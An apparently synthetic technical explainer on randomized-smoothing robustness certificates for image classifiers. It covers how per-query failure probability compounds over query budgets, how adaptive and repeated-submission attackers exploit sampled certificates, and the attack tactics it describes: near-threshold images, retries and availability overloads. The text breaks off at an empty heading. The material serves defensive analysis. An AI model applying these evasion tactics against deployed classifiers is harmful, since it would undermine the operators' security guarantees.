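# Repeated attempts and query budgets in certificate-backed security claims

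## What a sampled certificate promises and what a security claim needs

A robustness certificate states that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of one particular input. Researchers developed these certificates because small, deliberate changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. For large models, the practical way to produce a certificate relies on random sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. That chance is easy to accept for a single image. But a deployed system answers many queries (inputs submitted to it), some from people who want it to fail and can try again, and a security claim has to cover all of those queries together.

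The attacks at issue are evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and looks for a small change to the input that moves the model to another class. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes them as variants of gradient descent, the kind of procedure used to train the model, which makes them simple to build. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion in its taxonomy of the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Defences tuned to known attacks tend to fail against new ones, whereas a certificate rules out every alteration within its distance that would change the prediction, however the attacker finds it. Certification still has a narrower meaning here than in software verification, where, as *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) points out, it means a proof that a program performs exactly as intended.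 In machine learning it concerns only whether a prediction changes near one input, and often only with high probability.

### Randomized smoothing

A smoothed classifier g is built from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, so every working system estimates it by running f on a finite number of noisy copies of x and counting each resulting class as a vote.

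Voting under noise makes g slow to change its answer as x moves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how slow. Let p be the top class's vote share, meaning the probability that f returns that class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, measured in the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of the distribution lies. A vote share of 50% gives a radius of zero, 84% gives about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ.

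The proof considers the worst case for f. An attacker who moves x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Among all base classifiers with vote share p at x, the one that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a vote share, so the result needs no assumption about the network's architecture. The result is also tight, because with two classes and no knowledge of f beyond p, nobody can certify a larger radius.

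These radii correspond to small changes in an image. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of ℓ₂ norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or a thousand pixels by 8 each. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of test images correctly and was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49%. More noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy. With σ = 1.0, the model certified 12% of images at radius 3.0, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

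### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Since p is unknown, the radius has to be computed from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure works as follows, with the sample sizes they used in most experiments.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run the base classifier on each, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share. The Clopper-Pearson method, which inverts the binomial distribution, gives a bound that exceeds the true share with probability at most α.
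4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, meaning decline to certify.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the candidate wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. With α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 0.57. The raw share of 0.99 would have given a radius of 0.58, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly here. The reduction is much larger near the top of the range, because even a unanimous vote supports a lower bound of only 0.001^(1/100,000), or roughly 0.99993. These settings therefore cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

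The procedure needs two separate samples because a class may lead in the first sample partly by chance, and reusing the same votes would bias the lower bound upward. A wrong guess from the first sample does not weaken the guarantee, because a class that is not the true winner has a vote share of at most one half. CERTIFY can return such a class only when the lower bound exceeds its true share, which happens with probability at most α.

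PREDICT, the second procedure, is for systems that need an answer but no radius. It draws perhaps 100 noisy copies and tests whether the split between the two leading classes could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. If the test's p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, it needs at least a 67–33 split to return an answer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, against 110 seconds for CERTIFY. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of test images, and with 10,000 copies on 1%.

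With α = 0.001, a run of CERTIFY has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a class and a radius within which g does not always return that class. A run of PREDICT has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a class other than g(x). Both probabilities are over the sampling noise alone, with the input, the base classifier and σ fixed. The guarantee is therefore pointwise, meaning that it holds for each input separately rather than on average over a population of images. It holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen carefully, provided the noise is fresh (drawn independently for each query, after the input is fixed).

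α limits how often the system certifies an image at a radius where the image is not robust. This is easy to confuse with the proportion of issued certificates that are false, which α does not limit. If an attacker submits only images that are not robust at the radius the system relies on, every certificate the system issues at that radius is false, however small α is.

α also has nothing to do with whether the label is correct. On 23% of the images in the test of PREDICT with 100 copies, sampling worked as intended and the procedure returned the smoothed classifier's own answer, but that answer was wrong.

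The two-round design is still in use. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it, including the Clopper-Pearson bound, to perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints used to match images. Some recent work tries to avoid the computation that sampling requires at the time of use. *RRISE* (2026), for example, obtains a radius from a single pass through a surrogate network and divides α between two error terms. Any claim built on certificates should follow the rule in *Robust Privacy* (2026), which counts a query without a valid certificate as an abstention and gives it no radius, because leaving such queries out would overstate the guarantee.

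### Certifying the input that arrives

Research papers usually certify clean test images. A deployed system has only the input it receives, which may already be perturbed, so it certifies that input. Because distance is symmetric, the certificate also covers the original if the perturbation is within the certified radius.

Suppose an attacker moves an original input x by at most r, and the system receives the result, x′. The system runs CERTIFY on x′ and accepts the prediction only if the certified radius R is greater than r. If the certificate is true, g gives the same class to every point closer to x′ than R. Those points include x, which is within r of x′, so the system establishes that g would have given x the same class without seeing x.

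Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe this as the standard use of a certificate, and add a warning for cases where distance is not symmetric. If the attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate has to hold for deletions, because deleting those words restores the original. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the same reasoning to build a detector that flags every input without a certificate. No perturbation within the limit can change an input's class without being flagged, though the detector also flags some harmless inputs.

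An attacker can still make the system abstain. The quantity σΦ⁻¹(p) for a given class changes by no more than the distance the input moves, so a perturbation of size r can reduce a true radius of R to R − r. Sampling error aside, the perturbed input is sure to be certified at r only if the original's radius is more than 2r. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues found 46% of test images correct and certified at radius 0.5, but 37% at radius 1.0. An operator who relies on r = 0.5 and also needs service to continue under attack should plan on 37%.

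### The claim for a whole system

A security claim describes a service over time, so it needs parameters that do not appear in CERTIFY. In a form that can be checked, it might read:

> In a period of length T, an attacker submits at most Q queries, each an original input altered by at most r in ℓ₂ norm. The system accepts a prediction only if it has a certificate of radius greater than r. The probability that the system issues any false certificate in that period is at most δ. If it issues none, every accepted prediction equals the smoothed classifier's prediction for the original input.

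Q is the query budget and δ is the claim-level failure probability. A false certificate is one issued for an input that is not robust at r, the radius the system relies on. An operator might choose a period of thirty days, Q = 10,000, r = 0.5 and δ = 1%. Most of these values have to come from outside the certification procedure.

| Part of the claim | What one run of CERTIFY gives | What the operator still has to supply |
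|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit r | A radius to compare with r | Grounds for believing that attackers stay within r, in that norm |
| Period T | Nothing | A start, an end, and a rule for when the count restarts |
| Query budget Q | Nothing | A limit that the system enforces, and a way to tell whose query is whose |
| Failure probability δ | α, for one input | An argument from α to δ that holds when the attacker picks each query after seeing earlier answers |
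| Correct labels | Nothing | Evidence of the smoothed classifier's accuracy on originals |

The step from α to δ matters most for sampled certificates, since the chance of at least one false certificate can grow with every query. That step depends on what kind of guarantee α expresses. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the compute-heavy certificate with a test that runs the model once, and they bound a marginal rate, meaning that on average over future inputs, at most a fraction α pass the test with a changed prediction. The bound allows for any perturbation within the limit, but it assumes that the unaltered original comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who is also free to choose the original can break that assumption. The reduced computation may justify using the test for ordinary traffic, but its marginal bound is a weaker basis for a claim about Q hostile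 queries than CERTIFY's guarantee for each input.

The perturbation limit deserves as much suspicion as the budget. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one brightness step out of 255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of about 1.5, three times the radius in the example above, yet hardly anyone would notice it. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker who works in a different norm, or who rotates or shifts the image, can fool a certified model without contradicting its certificate. They also argue that only people with trusted access should see the certificates, since knowing the radius helps an attacker work out where to search.

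### False certificates and uncovered attempts

An attempt is a query meant to cause a wrong accepted output, and it can succeed in two ways. One is through a false certificate, where the attempt was within the limit but the random votes happened to be misleading, so the system issued a certificate it should have withheld. The defender controls this risk, which is measured by δ, and can reduce it with more samples, a smaller α or a smaller Q.

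The other is an uncovered attempt, to which no certificate applies and which lowering α does not prevent. The alteration may be larger than r, or of a kind that the norm measures badly. The system may have abstained from certifying and fallen back on the base classifier's answer. Or the attacker may have found an unaltered image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, and a certificate of stability does not protect against a wrong label.

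A system can issue a certificate during an uncovered attempt, and the certificate can even be true. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports an ImageNet picture with a large but visually subtle alteration. The smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered picture and certified the wrong label at a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the unmodified picture. Judged by certified radius alone, the attack would have seemed the safer input. Cullen and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a classifier that returns the same class, with an expectation of 0.75, for every possible input. This classifier is useless, even though it certifies every input. Wrong labels are also certified on ordinary data. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correct, so about one image in seven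 had a certificate for the wrong class.

An uncovered attempt can still fail. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own ImageNet model on images that it had classified correctly and certified. With perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, the attack changed the predicted class for 17% of the images, and with up to twice the radius, for 53%. These results are for one attack on one model, and a better attack could only raise the percentages. A claim about uncovered attempts has to rest on this sort of evidence, whereas δ follows from a proof.

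Certificates that involve no sampling show this separation clearly. Wong and Kolter enclose all the outputs a network could produce from inputs within the limit in a larger convex region, then check whether any point in that region would change the class. The calculation gives the same result every time, so it has no α, and the certificates stay valid however many queries are made. The software must still be correct. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that the mathematics gives from the radius that an implementation computes. An attacker can also still make attempts that the certificates don't cover, possibly more than with smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a sampling-free method with 35.0% of ImageNet images correct and certified at radius 0.14, against 56% for smoothing, though on a slightly different architecture. Many of the other images might still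 be classified correctly under most perturbations, as *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) notes of inputs that fail its own interval-based certification. But at 35%, an operator who accepts only certified predictions would refuse or mislabel almost two in three clean images. An operator who answers the rest anyway has no proved bound on how many of those answers an attacker can change.

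## A million queries against a classifier certified at one in a thousand

The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 is a convenient example for calculating δ from α. They usually used 100,000 votes per certificate and α = 0.001. Suppose an operator runs the version with σ = 0.5, accepts a prediction only if its certified radius exceeds r = 0.5, and lets an attacker submit Q queries. The operator wants to bound the chance of at least one false certificate.

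### How the risk grows with the number of queries

Let F₁ be the event that query 1 receives a false certificate, F₂ the same for query 2, and so on. Each event has probability at most α. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound, and here it gives

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ Qα.

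The events may depend on each other in any way. Qα is also an upper bound on the average number of false certificates over the whole budget.

A slightly sharper bound comes from multiplying. If every query avoids a false certificate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever happened before it, then all Q queries avoid one with probability at least (1 − α)^Q, so

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^Q.

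| Queries at α = 0.001 | Qα | 1 − (1 − α)^Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 693 | 69.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | above 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | above 100% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | above 100% | 100%, to more than 400 decimal places |

The two bounds nearly agree when Qα is small, which is the only range where a claim is worth making, so the simpler Qα is enough for planning. At a million queries both are useless, because they allow an average of up to a thousand false certificates. A false certificate may still be unlikely, but the proof no longer rules out that one is almost certain to occur.

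### An attacker who chooses each query after seeing the last answer

CERTIFY's guarantee is for an input fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker uses each answer to pick the next query. Both bounds still hold against such an attacker if each query gets fresh noise, because the proof treats each query separately, conditional on everything that came before it.

1. Write down the full record before query t: all earlier inputs, the noise that the system drew for them, the votes, the answers and any random choices of the attacker's own. This is more than the attacker sees.
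2. Given that record, the attacker's next input is one particular image. It makes no difference how clever the strategy was that produced it.
3. The system now draws new noise, independent of the record and therefore of the image. CERTIFY's guarantee applies to this image as it would to any other, so the chance of a false certificate, given the record, is at most α.
4. Averaging over all possible records leaves the chance for query t at α or less. Adding up the Q queries gives Qα.
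5. For the sharper bound, take only the records that contain no false certificate so far. From each of them, query t avoids one with probability at least 1 − α. Repeating this from the first query to the last gives (1 − α)^Q.

An attacker who stops early gains nothing, since the unused queries can only count as harmless.

The attacker may learn a great deal about the model, or may know all of it from the start, but this knowledge doesn't help predict noise that the system has yet to draw. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same assumption in their threat model. Their attacker has the network's parameters and the clean input but no control over inference, and the system needs no permanently secret seed because it draws new noise for every query. Step 3 fails if the system reuses noise or draws it predictably. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies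 events over a whole sequence of control steps, similarly requires the operator to fix the event independently of the samples or use a method that covers all candidate events simultaneously.

Security proofs for machine learning used this kind of sum early on. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) takes a union bound over an attacker's Q queries to an ensemble of classifiers, then another over the M classifiers, which multiplies the failure probability by M.

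Marginal guarantees also fail at step 3. *RRISE* trains a surrogate network to predict the vote share and corrects its predictions by one fixed offset. The guarantee is for an input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. But the surrogate always gives the same output for the same image, so if it overstates an image's radius, that image gets a false certificate every time, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it. For ordinary traffic from the calibration distribution, the union bound still holds, but the product formula does not, because all the queries share one calibration set and an unlucky set raises the risk for all of them.

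### Why the true risk is usually lower

α is a ceiling, and most inputs stay far below it. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, a true vote share of 84.13% is just enough to guarantee robustness at r. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, CERTIFY accepts when the candidate wins about 84,490 of them. An input with a true share of 84.13% reaches that count about once in a thousand runs. At a true share of 84%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.497, the chance is already down to about one in 100,000. At 83%, a radius of 0.477, it is below 10⁻³⁰. Only inputs in a very narrow band just under the threshold come anywhere near α.

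The Clopper-Pearson bound has a little more slack because votes come in whole numbers. It can take only n + 1 different values, so its failure probability is usually below α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives an example with 100 votes and α = 0.001. If the true vote share is above about 93%, the bound cannot exceed it for any vote count, so the chance of failure is zero. He also offers a randomised version of the interval that returns somewhat larger radii but removes this slack, so its failure probability is exactly α.

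The radius formula is also pessimistic, since it assumes the worst possible base classifier. Even if CERTIFY issues a certificate based on an overestimated vote share, the certificate is still true as long as the smoothed classifier does not change class within r. Cohen and colleagues' attack changed the class for only 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius, which suggests that such certificates are often true.

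None of this justifies a smaller number in the claim. An attacker with a copy of the model can estimate vote shares offline, collect images whose shares are just under the threshold, and submit a different one each time. Each image passes with probability close to α.

### Choosing α from the budget

The operator can run the sum backwards. To keep the chance of any false certificate below δ over Q queries, set

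α = δ/Q.

The thirty-day example in the previous section, with Q = 10,000 and δ = 1%, needs α = 10⁻⁶. A million queries with δ = 10⁻³ need α = 10⁻⁹. Inverting the sharper bound would allow α = 1.0005 × 10⁻⁹, too small a gain to justify the extra calculation. Leaving α at 0.001 and limiting the queries instead would be far more restrictive, since δ = 10⁻³ would then allow only one query.

A millionfold reduction in α sounds expensive, but its effect on the radius is small. When all n votes agree, the lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), and the largest radius the system can certify is

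σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, this maximum is about 1.91 at α = 10⁻³ and 1.77 at α = 10⁻⁹. Tripling the votes at α = 10⁻⁹ restores the α = 10⁻³ maximum exactly, because α^(1/n) depends only on the ratio of log(1/α) to n, and the logarithm of a billion is three times the logarithm of a thousand.

For split votes there is a useful approximation from Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency*. If the true vote share is p, the radius comes out on average near

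σΦ⁻¹(p − z√(p(1 − p)/n)),

where z is the number of standard deviations that α demands. z² grows roughly in proportion to log(1/α), so the number of votes must grow at about that rate to keep the same safety margin. For CERTIFY's one-sided bound, z goes from 3.09 at α = 10⁻³ to 6.00 at α = 10⁻⁹, which makes the exact factor 3.8 rather than 3. Near unanimity the approximation is unreliable and the formula for unanimous votes is the one to use.

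An operator who doesn't collect more votes loses little. In the earlier example of 99,000 votes out of 100,000 at σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.57 to 0.56. In the current example, the number of votes needed for acceptance at r = 0.5 rises from about 84,490 to about 84,830. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. The number of votes collected also matters less than one might expect. Seferis and colleagues report that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence.

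This logarithmic growth applies to sampling at the time of use. The faster methods that followed need a number of calibration images that grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. RRISE takes its offset from a high quantile of the surrogate's errors on M calibration images, and a quantile that allows failures in a fraction γ of cases requires at least 1/γ − 1 images. For a failure rate of α = 10⁻⁹, that is about a billion images. The calibration rule of Zargarbashi and colleagues needs about as many, because it includes a term of 1/(n + 1), where n is here the number of calibration images, and this term has to stay below α. Even if marginal guarantees held against hostile inputs, they could not reach the failure rates that a large query budget requires.

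### Retries and early stopping by the defender

So far each query has led to one run of CERTIFY. Operators may be tempted to run it again when it abstains on an image that a customer cares about, but each new run is another chance for misleading votes. Allowing up to k runs per query raises the ceiling on the chance of a false certificate from α to kα, so ten tries at α = 0.001 allow a chance of up to 1%. With no limit on retries, an input just below the threshold is sure to pass eventually. Adding 100,000 votes to the old ones and testing the total at the same α also counts as a second try. As Voráček explains, the first test has already used up the failure budget, so the operator cannot carry out another test at all.

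Setting α = δ/(Qk) accounts for a limit of k tries per query. With ten tries, α must be 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, which requires about a ninth more votes when all votes agree.

Stopping early has the same flaw if the operator watches the votes come in and accepts as soon as the bound clears the threshold, because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds only for a number of votes chosen beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes this problem in experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, where researchers check the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and then decide whether to continue. Stopping early to abstain is harmless, since the system then issues no certificate.

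Confidence sequences solve the problem. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, *all* of the intervals contain the true vote share. The operator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. Voráček constructs them for smoothing in two ways.

Voráček's schedule spreads α, the total error probability allowed, over a series of looks. It recomputes the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and at 2ᵏ votes it allots α/(k(k + 1)). These shares are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* instead allots a share after every sample, in proportion to 1/n², which is valid but gives a wider margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true mean, and a total error of 0.001, the margin after 1,024 samples is ±6.1 percentage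 points for a single planned look, ±7.8 for Voráček's schedule, and ±10.4 for a share after every sample.

The other construction works like a series of bets. For each possible vote share p, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether the next vote will go to the candidate class, at odds that are fair if p is the true share. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). So at α = 0.001, the procedure can discard any p for which the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000. The remaining values form the current interval, and a binary search finds its ends.

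Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the votes needed to decide whether an image was certifiable at a given radius. For these tests he recomputed the first method's bound after every 10% increase in votes, instead of every doubling, and adjusted the shares of α to match. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, works in up to four stages, from 100 votes to 120,000, and gives each stage a quarter of α.

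| Average votes per image | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, α/4 each | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| A look after every 10% more votes | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three are far below the customary 100,000. The advantage over the staged method varies, and with a retrained model at r = 1.25 it shrank to 1,665 votes against 2,266. The savings also come from measuring no more than the decision requires. To estimate the vote share to an interval of width 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, both of Voráček's methods still needed almost 200,000 votes on average, while the staged method needed about 769,000.

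*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. It samples answers to one prompt, counts those that violate a requirement, and stops once the bound shows whether the violation rate is acceptable. Its formula needs correcting before reuse. As printed, it corresponds under Hoeffding's inequality to an error share of 1/(k + 1) at 2ᵏ samples. The sum of these shares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so they exceed the total error they are supposed to divide. Voráček's schedule does not have this defect.

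### Many certificates at once

Image segmentation raises the same problem within a single picture. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so certifying a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes a million tests. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false certificate among all N pixels. Its simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each pixel at α/N, where α is the overall error rate allowed. This is the same calculation as δ/Q, and for a million pixels and an α of 0.001 it gives the same 10⁻⁹.

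The same work prefers Holm's method, which sorts the tests from strongest evidence to weakest and compares their p-values with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on up to α, stopping at the first test that fails. This keeps the same overall guarantee, and the model abstains on fewer pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls Holm's method strictly better and uses the corrections to make all of a model's certificates hold simultaneously, while *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses Bonferroni.

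A live service cannot use Holm because it must answer each query before seeing the next, but it can apply Voráček's schedule across queries rather than across looks. If query number t runs at α = δ/(t(t + 1)), the α values sum to at most δ however long the service runs, and the proof for adaptive attackers still holds unchanged. With δ = 10⁻³, the millionth query runs at α ≈ 10⁻¹⁵. At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest radius that query can certify is 1.70, compared with 1.77 under a fixed budget of a million queries. The service can therefore bound the risk of false certificates without limiting queries, as long as it counts them reliably.

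Corrections also appear inside a single certificate. CERTIFY groups all the rival classes together, whereas a method that bounds each class separately has to divide α among them. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, tests each of m classes at α/m and finds this conservative for small samples, but less so as the samples grow. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) partitions the classes to get exact coverage more efficiently. Dividing α can still increase the certified radius. When Voráček used part of α for the runner-up class, the average radius in one CIFAR-10 experiment rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

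People who try to break certificates also need to correct for the number of attempts they make. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the rounding attack from *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, and points out that anyone who tests enough candidate images will find an apparent counterexample by luck.

### What certification costs the defender

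One certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, one card can issue about 785 certificates a day and would need 3.5 years to issue a million. Certifying at α = 10⁻⁹ without losing radius would take three times the votes, which raises the time to 10.5 years. An operator would need about 128 of these cards to serve the million queries within thirty days. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

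The slowness happens to limit the query rate, but it doesn't protect much. At the published α, a single card can run 693 queries in 21 hours, which raises the bound to 50%. A security claim also shouldn't rely on this limit, because a card ten times faster gives the attacker ten times as many queries in the same time. If an operator upgrades the hardware without lowering α, the claim becomes weaker even though the model hasn't changed.

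An attacker can also overload the system, because the defender runs a neural network 100,000 times for each image the attacker sends. A few thousand queries a day can fill the queue and shut out everyone else. How the system responds to that load affects the security claim. It can safely cut the number of votes, since α still holds and the system only certifies smaller radii and abstains more often. Answering without a certificate is unsafe because the claim no longer covers those ordinary queries. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a related attack in which crafted inputs make the model abstain repeatedly, so that the system runs constantly on its fallback. An attacker who knows that the fallback is weaker has a strong incentive to do this.

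Procedures that reduce average computation help less against hostile traffic than those averages suggest. Confidence sequences finish quickly on clear cases, but the number of votes they need grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold. In the running example, an image one percentage point from the threshold takes roughly ten thousand votes to decide, and an image a tenth of a point away takes over a million. An attacker can choose images that close to the threshold, so the operator needs to cap the number of votes and have the system abstain at the cap. A two-stage variant from Zargarbashi and colleagues runs a quick test first and the full certificate only when the quick test rejects, which reduces the average on ImageNet from 2,000 network passes to 829. An attacker would send images that fail the quick test and so require the full certificate. The combined guarantee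 also remains marginal.

### Adding the attempts that no certificate covers

False certificates are only part of the risk. Every successful attempt either exploits a false certificate or is an uncovered attempt, so one more union bound gives

P(any attempt succeeds) ≤ Qα + P(some uncovered attempt succeeds).

The bound holds however the two terms are related. If Qα is 0.1% and the operator's testers estimate a 5% chance of an uncovered success over the whole period, the total is at most 5.1%. Cutting α by another factor of a thousand would lower that bound only to 5.0001%, so the money would be better spent on reducing the second term.

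The term for uncovered attempts has no guaranteed formula for compounding over repeated attempts. If u is a success rate measured on test images, 1 − (1 − u)^Q is a valid bound over Q attempts only if u limits the chance of *every* attempt, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier ones. Fresh noise guarantees this for false certificates, but nothing guarantees it for uncovered attempts. A measured rate is an average over certain images and one kind of attack, and an attacker who has seen a thousand answers may do much better on the next try. Even if each attempt did have an independent chance of one in 10,000, a million attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. More votes per certificate would not change that, but a limit of 100 attempts would reduce the chance to about 1%.

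## Submitting the same image again and again

The simplest way to use up a query budget is to submit one image many times. This requires no knowledge of the model, and it can work against any classifier that draws fresh noise for each query, because every submission gets a new vote. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who only resubmits the same unaltered image and looks only at the returned label. They call the effect the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

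If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each submission, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability p^N. The previous section used the same compounding formula, but here no proof limits the chance of an error, because a plain vote comes without a certificate. Every successful attack is therefore an attempt that no certificate covers.

Lucas and colleagues compare this classifier with a version that resets the random seed before each prediction and so adds the same noise every time. That version always gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. They write that p^N can never exceed q, the fixed-seed version's accuracy. This is true on average over many images, but it can fail for a single one. If the fixed noise causes the fixed-seed version to mislabel an image, it gets that image wrong every time, while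 the randomized version still gets it right some of the time.

Their experiment applied smoothing to the CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results and divided them into groups of n. The most common class in each group counted as one prediction. With n = 100, the number Cohen and colleagues used for quick predictions, each image has 1,000 predictions from which to estimate p, the probability that a single prediction is correct. Averaging p^N over the images gives the accuracy that remains after N submissions. For every n they tried, accuracy fell as N grew, while the fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed constant.

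The images in this experiment were ordinary test images, so the decline comes from repetition alone. An attacker who first moved an image towards the decision boundary would succeed more often. The experiment also used a plain vote that never abstained. 1,000 predictions per image are too few to detect error rates much below one in a thousand, so the estimates are little help in judging attackers with very large query budgets.

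### A borderline image

If the base classifier returns the right class for 55% of an image's noisy copies and one particular wrong class for the other 45%, the smoothed classifier labels the image correctly. A system that goes by the majority of 100 votes mislabels it whenever the wrong class gets at least 51, counting a tie as correct. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is 13.5%. Over ten submissions, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.865¹⁰, or about 76%.

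With a fixed seed, the chance would stay at 13.5% however often the attacker tried, since everything depends on the one set of noise.

Repeated submission can also work on images farther from the boundary. If the wrong class gets 35% of the votes in the long run, the smoothed classifier is truly robust within 0.39σ of the image. But a majority vote of 100 still picks the wrong class about 7 times in 10,000, so the probability that at least one of a thousand submissions succeeds is 52%.

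PREDICT guards against this by abstaining on close votes. Its threshold of 67 votes out of 100 changes the odds on the 55–45 image as follows.

| | Majority of 100 votes | PREDICT, 100 votes, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 86.5% | 0.98% |
| Wrong label | 13.5% | 0.00076% |
| Abstention | 0% | 99.0% |
| At least one wrong label in 10 submissions | 76% | 0.0076% |
| At least one wrong label in 1,000 submissions | almost 100% | 0.75% |
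| At least one wrong label in 1,000,000 submissions | almost 100% | 99.95% |

The error falls by a factor of nearly 18,000, to far below the α that PREDICT guarantees, but a million submissions still defeat PREDICT. The attacker can do better by choosing an image whose votes are split almost evenly. PREDICT mislabels such an image about 0.044% of the time, so about 1,600 submissions give an even chance of success.

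This protection also denies answers to honest users. Someone who submits the 55–45 image gets an answer about once in a hundred tries. PREDICT abstains less often on ordinary ImageNet photographs, because the vote on most of them isn't close. With 1,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues saw it abstain on 4%, a third of the rate with 100. More votes also help with the 55–45 image. With 1,000 votes PREDICT needs 553 for one class, which the right class reaches in about 44% of submissions, and the chance of a wrong label falls below one in ten billion. With 10,000 votes it gives the right label almost every time. But the attacker can respond by moving the image closer to an even split, where PREDICT mostly abstains even with 10,000 votes.

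### Attackers who search for the boundary

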